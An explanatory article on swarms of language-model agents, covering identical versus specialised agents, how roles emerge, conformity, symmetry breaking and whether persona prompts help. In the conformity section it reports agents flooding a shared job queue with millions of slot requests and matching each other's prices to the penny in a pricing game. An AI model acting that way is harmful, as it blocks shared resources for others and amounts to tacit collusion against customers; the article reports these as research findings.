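# Identical or specialised agents in a swarm, and how their roles arise

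## What makes two agents copies, and what can make them differ?

A swarm of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that work at the same time, usually on a common project, with little or no central direction. Each program is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. Swarms suit work that splits into many pieces. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a swarm of sixteen agents, all running the company's Claude model, that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) in two weeks.

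Anyone setting up a swarm has to choose between copies of one model and a mix of agents with different models, instructions or tools. These options are more alike than they look, because copies can take on different jobs once they are running, and agents assigned different roles can still make the same mistakes.

### What an agent is

An agent is a language model running in a loop with instructions, tools and a record of its own steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into the model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls the model, runs any tool called in the model's output, adds the result to the record and then calls the model again.

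The model itself keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced). *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model will use that fact for the rest of the session, but it won't have it when the next user asks.

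What looks like an agent's memory is therefore text that the harness gives the model again. An agent's context is all the text it can see when it chooses its next step: standing instructions, the task, messages, files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formalises the loop and ends each round with an update, m(t+1) = ψ(m(t), h(t)), where m is the agent's memory and h combines what it observed, what it did and what came back. After one round, an agent's memory can already hold something that no other agent's does.

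Copies are agents that run the same weights. Exact copies also start with the same prompt, tools and budget, which is the amount of tokens (words or pieces of words), steps, time or money an agent may use before its run ends. Even exact copies are separate processes, so what one learns doesn't reach the others unless it is passed on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one session (the lead) can start others as "teammates". According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate has its own context and does not receive the lead's conversation history. If the lead has learned that a library is broken, a new teammate won't have that information until somebody puts it in the starting prompt, a message or a file.

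*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes David Chalmers's distinction between a model, which is an abstract function, and a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation. On this view, two copies are separate virtual instances of the same model.

Strictly, a group is homogeneous when all its agents have the same configuration, and heterogeneous when they differ in model, prompt or tools. Researchers often use the terms more loosely. Qi and colleagues, for example, call agents homogeneous if they run on the same model, even when their prompts assign them different roles, so a team described as homogeneous in one paper may count as heterogeneous in another.

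### Nine sources of difference

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by their context, their scaffolding (the harness and tools) and their underlying model. A finer list is more useful because parts of the context come from different places and at different times.

| Source of difference | Who or what sets it, and when |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The designer, beforehand |
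| System prompt and persona | The designer, beforehand |
| Task text | The designer, or a lead agent when it hands out work |
| Tools and permissions | The designer, beforehand |
| Random sampling | The designer sets how much; the draws happen during the run |
| Order of arrival | The designer, by staggering the starts, or accidents of timing |
| What the agent has read in shared state | Arises during the run |
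| The agent's own history | Arises during the run |
| Remaining budget | The designer sets the starting sum; the remainder arises during the run |

Different weights are the deepest of these differences because they remain when the context is gone. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents, each with its own trained adapter (a small set of extra weights), in a game where some players must clean so that apples can grow. Three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. They divided the work this way without any label assigning them these roles. The same training recipe produced no coordination in a cooking game, so separate weights allow roles to form but don't guarantee them.

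An agent's system prompt holds its standing instructions, which may include a persona, such as a profession or a character. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents on one model guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses, and the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". If all ten respond in the same way, they overshoot and then undershoot together. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, differences appeared between individual agents and persisted from round to round.

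Task text and tools are more straightforward differences. One agent may be asked to fix the login page and another the payment form, or one may be allowed to edit files while the other can only read them. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) distinguishes tools from personas, which people often conflate: "A role can name an identity or bind a capability". Typical lists of roles mix the two. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the tester has a test runner and coverage tools, while the reviewer has no tools and differs from the other agents by its instructions.

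Random sampling can make copies differ. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token, so copies that see the same text behave almost identically. In one test in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), such pairs completed no episode in which they had to split up. At a higher temperature, copies diverge by chance, and the effects can last because each agent's first actions go into its record and influence what it does next.

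Shared state is anything several agents can read and change, such as a message board or a code repository. Coordination through the traces agents leave there is called stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. Qi and colleagues classify something close to it as "implicit communication", where agents respond to changes in their surroundings and to each other's visible behaviour instead of to messages. Order of arrival also affects agents through shared state, so an agent that starts ten minutes late reads exactly what the first agent read if the board hasn't changed.

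An agent does not automatically see its remaining budget. Carlini found that Claude could not tell the time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests. A budget can influence an agent's choices only if the harness writes the figure into the context; otherwise it just ends the run when it runs out.

### Three copies and a task board

An invented case shows how several of these sources combine. A woman wants a small program that reads bank statements and adds up spending by category. She writes the request on a task board, opens an empty code repository and starts three exact copies, A, B and C, a few minutes apart. Each can use up to 200,000 tokens. They have the same prompt, with instructions to read the board, take whatever most needs doing, post a note about it and repeat until the program is finished. The prompt doesn't mention builders, testers or reviewers.

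A starts at 10:00 and finds the request but no code. It posts that it is writing the importer, the part that reads the statements, and begins. So far, A differs from the others only in having started first. If either of them had started first, it would have seen the same text and very probably done the same thing.

B starts at 10:06, when the board has A's note and the repository has half an importer. Because A has taken that job, B starts on tests. The agents do different work because their shared state changed, and the six-minute delay matters only because A wrote something during it. If A had posted and saved nothing, B would probably have started a second importer.

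When C starts at 10:15, the importer is done and has tests, two of which fail. No agent has claimed the job of finding out why, so C reads A's code against the failing tests and posts comments. The difference again comes from shared state, which now includes the work of two agents.

At 10:30 the importer works and three jobs are open: writing code for the category totals, writing tests for that code, and checking the result. Any of the three copies could do any of these jobs. But A's context contains the code it has written, B's contains the test set-up, and C's contains a list of weak spots, so each takes the job that continues its earlier work. The division of work now comes from the agents' own histories and has begun to repeat.

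Around 10:50 one feature is left, an export to spreadsheets. B's test runs have printed long logs, and its harness shows 20,000 tokens left, while A has 90,000. Because A has more left, it builds the export. B reruns the old tests without writing new ones, and C reviews the export.

The agents had the same weights, prompt, tools and original request throughout. If A and C had swapped starting times, they would very likely have swapped jobs. If the woman cleared A's context at 11:00, A would return to the board as a newcomer, with nothing in it that makes it a builder. If all three had started at the same second, they would have read identical boards, and only random sampling could have led them to choose different jobs. Random sampling is unreliable for this. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model together, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

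Practice is messier than this story. Anthropic warns that Claude Code teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, and a stale entry like that would have changed what C did. But Carlini's compiler project did use the basic mechanism. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another.

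### Assigned and emergent roles

A role is a recurring pattern of work that distinguishes one agent from others in the group. A task is a single unit of work, so C was not a reviewer at 10:15, when it had reviewed one thing. Role differentiation is the process by which agents take on different roles.

Designers assign roles by writing them into prompts or by restricting an agent's tools. Emergent roles form during the run, as they did for A, B and C. Carlini's project had both kinds of division. Most agents took the next obvious problem from the common pool, but Carlini also told one agent to merge duplicate code, another to criticise the design as an experienced programmer would, and another to write documentation. In a purer case of emergence, Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and fifteen open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their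 own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) goes further and treats a role as a function that the task context activates, which an agent can change "at zero switching cost". This is true of the weights, since A can become a tester without retraining, but it leaves out the time A would spend reading. Carlini's agents began each session with an empty context and spent considerable time orienting themselves, so an agent that already has the relevant files in its context has an advantage on the next job of the same kind.

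### Roles, perspectives and errors

Suppose the bank writes 3 April as 03/04. A, the builder, reads this as 4 March and codes the importer accordingly. B, the tester, runs the same weights and writes tests that expect 4 March. C, the reviewer, finds that the code and tests agree and approves the code, so all three have made the same mistake.

An agent's role is what it does. Its perspective is what it counts as important or convincing when it looks at the same material as other agents. Its error pattern is where it goes wrong. Two agents can match on any of these and differ on the others. Anthropic suggests a code review in which three teammates read the same change, one for security, one for speed and one for test coverage. They share a role but have different perspectives. Two builders running on different models also share a role, but they may make different errors, such as misreading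 different dates.

Roles, perspectives and error patterns also need different kinds of evidence. A log of who did what is enough to establish a role. Finding a perspective requires giving every agent the same material and comparing their verdicts, preferably more than once, because a single disagreement may be a quirk of sampling. Finding error patterns requires giving all the agents questions with known answers and counting how often they miss the same ones, since a second opinion is less useful when agents share errors.

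The first kind of evidence can be strong even when results don't improve, as an experiment in *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) shows. Agents worked on hard mathematics problems with roles such as planner and executor, and then with the role text deleted but the same agents, order and budget. With roles, every agent proposed its own final answer in at most 12% of opening rounds. Without them, this happened in at least 85% of opening rounds on all three models tested. Some of that increase may come from the wording, since the role-free prompt also asked each agent for its current best answer. Still, the roles clearly changed who did what, and they did not improve the first answers.

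Good results from a team with roles are only weak evidence that the roles themselves helped. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when several agents do better than one, the cause may be the collaboration, the rules for taking turns, the care taken in writing the role prompts, or the extra computation.

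## How alike do identical agents behave, and what can separate them?

Agents that share a model, harness and context tend to make the same choices, even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" because they often act alike in situations where different people would do different things. A designer who wants thirty agents to do thirty different jobs therefore needs a way to make them act differently.

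### Conformity in Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's 30 agents were building a computer game, and 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of changes to the code and can have almost any name. In a writers' workshop, where agents wrote short stories and criticised each other's work, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on subject matter.

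Repeating a title does little harm, but agents also waste work by repeating whole projects. Anthropic told the agents in another swarm to work together and each create something impressive of their own. Over half built either ray tracers, which draw pictures by simulating light, or self-hosting compilers, which can translate their own source code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures. Communication doesn't prevent duplication unless agents use it to divide up the work.

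Agents failed more wastefully when Anthropic asked them to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. They soon started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Constant requests may help a single agent get ahead, but they block the queue for everyone when all the agents send them.

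*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains how this kind of overload can arise. Suppose 30 agents share a resource with room for ten. If each independently decides to use it with probability one third, ten use it on average, and the number is usually between seven and thirteen. If all 30 reason the same way from the same history, either all of them use it or none do. Agents can safely follow the same rule as long as each makes its own random draw.

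Sameness may not be the only cause of the jammed queue. A mixed group with no rule for taking turns might have jammed it too, and Anthropic reports no such comparison. The company also expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But it saw the same pattern in different settings. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better by cooperating, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, without direct messages.

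### Why larger groups can be more predictable

Adding more copies of an agent doesn't necessarily add variety. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups playing a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. The rules rewarded only agreement within a pair, but almost every group settled on one word.

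All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each state, and used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

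The outcome also depended on group size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically 100%. In a small group, a few chance choices early on can fill most of the agents' memories and determine the result, but in a large group they average out and the model's own tendencies determine it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

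Agents in the game are rewarded for matching, so agreement alone is weak evidence of conformity. More importantly, the winning word becomes predictable, and testing a single agent may not show which word it will be. Single agents on all four models had nearly the same leanings between "her" and "his", but groups on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

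### People and models in the same game

Riedl's number-guessing game is a version of one that psychologists had already tried on people. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) had 106 students play the earlier game in 18 groups of 2 to 17. In half of the games, the feedback also included the size of the error.

Players in this game do worse when they all react identically. Suppose the guesses of 17 players add up to five more than the target. Five players should lower their guesses by one and the other twelve should keep theirs. If all 17 go down by one, the total is twelve too low, and if each tries to correct the whole error, it is 80 too low. Identical corrections can reach the target only when the error divides evenly by the number of players. In the larger student groups, this happened in about 3% of the rounds in which players knew the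 size of the error.

The students in large groups solved this by splitting into emergent roles, with some continuing to adjust while others stopped. Many said afterwards that they had stopped near the target because they assumed someone else would react. Large groups finished faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested language models on the same game. In large groups that knew the size of the error, 19% of people kept one guess for a whole game, but no model agent did. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while model groups overshot by correcting about 139%. Agents running the same model sometimes gave identical guesses.

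In groups of four to seven, DeepSeek-V3 did better than people when prompted to reason step by step, needing 8.1 rounds on average compared with their 8.7. In groups of ten or more it did worse, needing 12.9 rounds to their 11.1. People also got faster over successive games, while most of the models didn't. The models tested, from the DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, are old by now, so current ones may behave differently.

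Mixing different models in one group made the guesses more varied but didn't help the group reach the target. Riedl similarly found that differences between agents did not improve group performance unless the agents also adjusted towards the shared target. Differences are useful when some agents change their guesses and others keep theirs. Maini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to keep its guess more often, and saved versions during training. The untrained model almost never kept its guess, and the final version almost always did. Groups running the intermediate versions often solved the most games.

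### Something has to differ first

An agent is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Two deterministic copies that start in the same state and see the same text will take the same first action and add the same lines to their records. If they then see the same result, they'll take the same second action, and so on. However capable the copies are, they can't separate until one of them receives a different input. Computer scientists call this kind of separation symmetry breaking.

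Dana Angluin proved the classical result in 1980, for networks of processors that have no names or numbers to tell them apart. The processors must elect a leader, so that exactly one ends up as "leader" and all the others as "not leader". This is about the smallest possible division of roles. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues explain in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that Angluin showed no deterministic procedure can elect a leader if the network folds onto a smaller one with every processor's immediate surroundings unchanged. A ring of six processors, for example, folds onto a ring of three, so that each processor lands on the one opposite. Opposite processors can then stay in the same state forever, so the procedure elects both or neither. The same is true of any ring whose length is a composite number.

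Several things can separate identical agents, and the simplest is randomness. If each of 30 agents flips a coin 20 times and reads the results as a binary number, two of them will share a number in only about one run in 2,400. The agents can then compare numbers and take jobs in numerical order.

Sampling already gives language models some randomness, but they are poor at making random choices. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and two open-weight models to choose at random between two equally good options. The models either gave the same answer every time or were influenced by the options' labels. In one reply, a model wrote, "I have no random number generator here". Raising the sampling temperature changed the wording of their answers but not how often they chose a worse option.

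Wang then gave the models a die, a tool that picks one of the agent's options using weights the agent sets. Twelve agents without memory or messages, six heading in each direction, moved along three lanes and had to avoid blocking each other. Without the die, a blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agent that saw the same surroundings again repeated its answer about nineteen times in twenty. On average, about three of the twelve agents were stuck in each round without the die, compared with fewer than one and a half with it. Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time even without a die, so current models differ a lot in how much useful randomness their answers contain.

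In another test, 81 agents on a grid each had to hold one of three roles, and two neighbours with the same role counted as a conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, still had between 17 and 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Opus 5.5 removed all of them, in 22 rounds from one starting position and 34 from another. Its agents sometimes rolled the die and accepted a worse role for a while, which let the group get out of arrangements that no single agent could improve. When asked for its reasons in separate trials, the model said that a neighbour with the same role faced the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both kept their roles. Agents without a conflict never rolled, so the roles stopped changing once no conflicts remained.

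Timing can also separate copies, as it did for A, B and C on their task board. Boldi and colleagues note that two connected processors can't elect a leader if they always act at the same instant, but can if only one acts at a time. Anthropic's 30 game-building agents started together, so none could read another's choice before making its own.

Position can also separate identical agents, because an agent with three neighbours sees something different from an agent with two. In Wang's lanes, when two agents met head-on, one could often see a third agent that the other couldn't. Without a die, this difference was enough for Opus 5.5 agents to get past each other within the round in about half of such meetings, and for GPT-6.2 Astra agents in about a fifth.

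A name or number can serve as a position too, but only if the agents use it to divide the work. Yuan and colleagues had pairs of copies collect eight targets without communicating, and a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. At temperature 0, both agents still went for the same target when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". They then told each agent to work out a division of the targets from the scene and take the share that matched its label. At temperature 0.7, pairs with these instructions completed 99% of the episodes, compared with 41% for pairs that had the labels but used an ordinary reasoning prompt.

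An agent may also try to predict what the other will do. When the other is a copy, this often means running the same reasoning twice. Agents in Yuan's experiments predicted their partner's target correctly more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same one, but about 30% when they had to choose different ones.

Some newer models are better at choosing different actions from their copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in single-round games without communication, after telling them that the other player ran on the same model. It compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. When players did best by choosing different actions, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible outcome, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. Two copies with exactly the same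 input couldn't do that reliably, so GPT-5.6 Luna probably used some difference between the players' positions in the game. The small models did better in games that rewarded matching choices, because reasoning alike helped them match.

### What sameness costs

Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 30 equally useful tasks, and each task needs only one agent. If they choose uniformly at random, the chance that no agent picks a particular task is (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36. On average, the agents therefore cover about 19 tasks (30 × 0.64) and leave 11 undone.

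Now suppose each agent picks the same favourite task with probability 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining 29. About 18 agents pick the favourite, the same share that chose "mvp-game-loop". Each agent picks each of the other tasks with probability 0.4/29, or about 0.014, so the chance that nobody picks a particular one is about 0.66. The group therefore covers about ten of those 29 tasks, or about 11 including the favourite.

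| How 30 agents choose among 30 tasks | Tasks covered on average |
|---|---|
| All make the same choice | 1 |
| Each picks one favourite with probability 0.6 | about 11 |
| Each picks uniformly at random | about 19 |
| They choose in turn and see what others have taken | 30 |

The gap remains if the agents choose again among the unfinished tasks. After a second round, the uniform choosers have less than one task left on average. If the others again share a favourite, they have about nine left.

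Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents choosing independently from the same probabilities over K targets will choose the same one at least 1/K of the time. With eight targets, their chance of choosing different ones is at most 7/8. To collect all eight in the minimum of four steps, they must choose different targets at every step, and the chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. If the two agents' inputs are the same, no shared prompt or temperature setting can raise this limit.

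In these calculations, every duplicate counts as waste, but a second agent may be worth having on a task where a single attempt often fails.

### How a small difference grows

A coin flip or a head start can separate two agents for one task, but a role requires the difference to last. Biologists have studied how this could happen in insect colonies, where workers that begin alike end up doing different jobs. In 1998 Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, modelled it with a response threshold, which is the level of demand at which a worker becomes likely to take up a task. The probability that a worker responds is

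P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the strength of the stimulus, such as how hungry the larvae are, and θ is the worker's threshold for that task. When s equals θ, the probability is 0.5. Doing the task lowers the worker's threshold, and not doing it raises the threshold.

If two identical workers have thresholds of 5 and the stimulus is 5, each acts with probability 25/50, or 0.5. By chance, one feeds the larvae and the other doesn't, so their thresholds move to 4 and 6. If the stimulus is still 5, their probabilities are now 25/41 and 25/61, or 0.61 and 0.41. The first worker is more likely to feed the larvae next time, which would lower its threshold again. If the thresholds reach 3 and 7, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.34.

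Doing the work widens the gap because it reduces the demand. If regular feeding brings the stimulus down to 3, the worker with a threshold of 3 still responds half the time, but the one with a threshold of 7 responds only about 16% of the time, so one worker's specialisation leaves less of the feeding to the other.

Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five workers and two tasks, with every threshold starting at 500. Small random differences in local conditions were enough to start the workers specialising, three in one task and two in the other. In simulations with 100 workers, no specialists formed once workers forgot faster than about a fifth of the speed at which they learned.

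The model is incomplete even for insects. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, argue that thresholds alone can't account for how real colonies divide their work. The model is still useful for swarms of agents because it shows how a single accident can lead to a lasting role when doing a job makes an agent more likely to do the same kind of job again.

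### Where agents differ from insects

A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so practice can't lower a threshold inside the model. Only the agent's context changes. A designer could measure something like a threshold by showing an agent the same task board many times and counting how often it takes the testing job. An agent with the test files already in its context might take that job more often than a newcomer would, but only while the files stayed there.

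An insect's habits fade more slowly. In one simulation, Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in one task, and the other 50 workers began to take over only after the specialists had been gone for more than 1,700 time steps. If the specialists were gone for more than 3,700 steps, their replacements tended to keep the job even when the specialists came back. A new agent, by contrast, can take over as soon as it has read the relevant files. Copying a specialist's context produces a second specialist at once, and Anthropic points out that people can fork or repurpose an agent at will.

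Past work also affects future work less predictably in agents than in the insect model, where doing a task always makes a worker more likely to do it again. For an agent, the effect depends on the prompt and on how the model responds to its own record of past actions. A single instruction to avoid repeating the same kind of work could reverse it. The record may also produce no role at all. The agents that Maini and colleagues tested had the earlier rounds and games in their context, but they kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target.

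## Does telling an agent its role make it a specialist?

Copies can end up doing different jobs by accident, but a designer can also assign roles beforehand by writing a different one into each prompt. Telling an agent that it is a tester changes how it writes and often what it does, but there is much less evidence that it makes the agent better at testing. Agents do better work when the role comes with something they lacked, such as a method or information about the problem.

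### Software companies made of agents

Two well-known systems from 2023 organised agents like the staff of a small software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a QA engineer (a tester). A role gave an agent more than a job title. The product manager could search the web, and the engineer could run code. Each agent also had to produce a set document. The product manager wrote the requirements, and the architect turned them into a list of files and a description of how the parts would connect. Agents read only the messages relevant to their role and started work once they had the documents they needed.

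Hong and colleagues then left out some of the roles on two programming tasks. An engineer working alone produced programs that didn't run, scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and people had to make ten corrections. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4 and reduced the corrections to 2.5 on average. But removing the architect also removes the design document and the computation used to write it. An agent with no title that wrote the same document might have helped just as much.

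*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the role titles themselves. Its agents had roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. When the researchers deleted the roles from every agent's system prompt, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Deleting the roles also lowered the overall quality score more than any other removal they tested.

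However, the deleted text contained instructions as well as titles. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote programs that worked only from the command line. A reviewer was told to check carefully for bugs, and without that instruction its comments were too general to lead to many changes. The instructions alone could explain both differences. The models are also very old. ChatDev ran on ChatGPT-3.5, and MetaGPT got its best results with GPT-4.

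### Identity and capability

A role that only names an identity, such as "You are an experienced tester", is a label in the prompt. A capability changes what the agent can do or how it must work, so tools, data, permissions and required workflows all count as capabilities.

In the bank-statement project, B wrote tests in which 03/04 meant 4 March. Calling B an experienced tester might not have changed that, because the same model would still be guessing the date format. B could have found the mistake if its role had included sample statements from the bank and a rule to check every date against them.

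A workflow and a role label can both be text in an agent's prompt, but the workflow specifies the next step, while a label such as "experienced tester" leaves the model to work out what a tester would do. Permissions restrict an agent more firmly than either, because an agent that can't edit files can't do a builder's work, whatever its prompt calls it.

An agent might not use a tool it has been given. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, by Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, describes a travel-planning agent on GPT-4o-mini that never called its tool when the prompt presented the tool as optional, and so produced no valid plan. The agent did call the tool when the prompt named it as the way to get prices. An agent on the newer Claude Opus 5 called the tool with both prompts.

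### Labels, plans, procedures and tools

The same study compares identity and capability directly. An agent on GPT-4o-mini had to write a program that learns to predict one column of a dataset from the others, such as the star rating of a Yelp review. The researchers ran each program and scored its predictions. They used five datasets and four conditions:

- a professional label and nothing else
- a label, plus a plan that the model wrote for itself before starting
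- a procedure, with instructions based on how expert data scientists work
- a tool that reported facts about the dataset, such as the type of each column and how many values were missing, without prescribing what to do with them

In each condition they tested an agent with no label and four agents labelled data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer. Four of the datasets required sorting cases into categories. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the five agents in each condition. F1 combines how often a program is right when it assigns a category with what share of that category's cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

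| Condition | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Label and the model's own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Expert procedure | 64.3–67.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 96.0–100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Dataset tool | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

Labels made practically no difference, and neither did a plan the model wrote for itself. The expert procedure more than doubled the score on Yelp, and an agent given the procedure without a label scored 96.0 on Yelp and 94.6 on Volkert. (A perfect score at predicting star ratings is surprising, and might mean that some column revealed the answer.) On the fifth dataset, where the programs predicted a number, the average error stayed close to 0.067 in all but one of the twenty runs.

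Orogat and colleagues conclude that a capability helps only when it constrains the workflow. Their WiFi results don't quite fit this, because the tool prescribed no workflow and still raised the score from 37.3 to at least 62. The results fit better with their practical advice to give an agent a tool when it lacks information and a procedure when it lacks a method. However, the tool lowered scores on EU-IT, and the researchers think the extra information drew the model towards columns it couldn't use.

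The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the differences between labels in the tool condition may be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and they note that labels may work differently on models that follow instructions better. More importantly for swarms, each agent worked alone. A label that adds no skill could still help a group if it stops the agents from all doing the same thing.

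### Personas in the guessing game

Riedl's number-guessing game can test whether labels help in this way, because agents that all react alike keep overshooting the target. Each of the ten agents in a group guessed a number from 0 to 50 without knowing how many others were playing. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts.

The control prompt gave the rules and told the agent to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that was still possible. The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of Andrej, a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The last prompt kept the persona and, as a secondary approach, asked the agent to think about what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs. It therefore gave the agent a small procedure for coordinating as well as an identity.

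The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, but their behaviour did. Riedl tested whether a statistical model fit the guesses better when each agent could have its own usual level or its own trend over the rounds. More groups showed lasting differences between agents with personas than without, and still more did when the prompt also mentioned the other agents.

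Lasting differences between agents can be useless, however. Suppose two agents have to make guesses that total 14, and A always guesses 4 while B always guesses 6. The agents are easy to tell apart, but they never succeed because their guesses always total 10.

### Measuring useful differences

Riedl used measures from information theory to separate useful differences from useless ones. These measures build on mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

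Suppose the target is 10, and A and B each flip a coin to choose between 4 and 6. Their guesses add up to the target only if they differ. Someone who sees either guess alone still puts the chance of a hit at one half, while someone who sees both knows whether they hit. The two guesses together give one bit of information about the outcome that neither gives alone, which is called synergy.

Now suppose B always copies A. The total is 8 or 12, and either agent's guess is enough to tell which. Both agents carry the same bit, so the information is redundant.

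Riedl applied these measures one round ahead. One test measured how much information two agents' current guesses together give about their next guesses that neither guess gives alone. Another measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the whole group's next error. On the second test, groups with the control or persona prompt scored around zero, while groups whose agents had to think about the others scored clearly above zero. Riedl takes this as a sign that these agents' behaviour had become tied to the shared goal.

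A measure like this can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with roles, so Riedl also compared the real records with two kinds of scrambled ones. The first kind swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. If A guessed 4, 4, 4 and B guessed 6, 6, 6, A might end up with 4, 6, 4 and B with 6, 4, 6. The totals are unchanged, but neither agent has a steady habit any more, so a pattern that disappears must have depended on who made which guess. The second kind shifts the agents' records in time relative to each other. Each agent keeps its own habits, but its guesses no longer line up with the others' from the same round, so a pattern that disappears depended on how the agents' guesses fitted together.

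Riedl concludes that personas produced stable individuals, and that agents complemented each other only when the prompt also told them to think about the others. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. On the two-agent synergy test, 37% of control groups and 44% of persona groups had significant results, compared with 18% of the groups told to think about the others. Those groups did better in some stricter tests, including one that first subtracted what agents would do if each followed binary search on its own. Even then, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. This looks more like agents aligning with the same feedback than like specialists complementing each other.

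These measures also led to Riedl's finding that differences help only when agents adjust towards the shared target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but each helped more when the other was higher.

### What the personas contributed

Which personas a group had made no detectable difference to its success, and groups with more varied personas did no better. The biographies seem to have worked by giving the model a way to distinguish the agents, and their content hardly mattered. One agent recommended starting near the middle, "whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". Its persona influenced the wording, but the advice was the same binary search that every agent had in its prompt. A plain number might have worked as well as a biography, though none of the three prompts tested this.

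Riedl repeated the experiment on four other models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60% of groups succeeded with the control prompt and 75% with personas. On Qwen3, the figures were 51% and 71%. With about 100 groups per prompt, these gaps are unlikely to be chance, so personas probably improved results on both models. Adding the instruction to think about the others lowered success again, to 71% on Gemini and 58% on Qwen3. Qwen3 agents generally had trouble with this kind of reasoning. They tended to keep reconsidering what the others were doing, and Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess when this happened.

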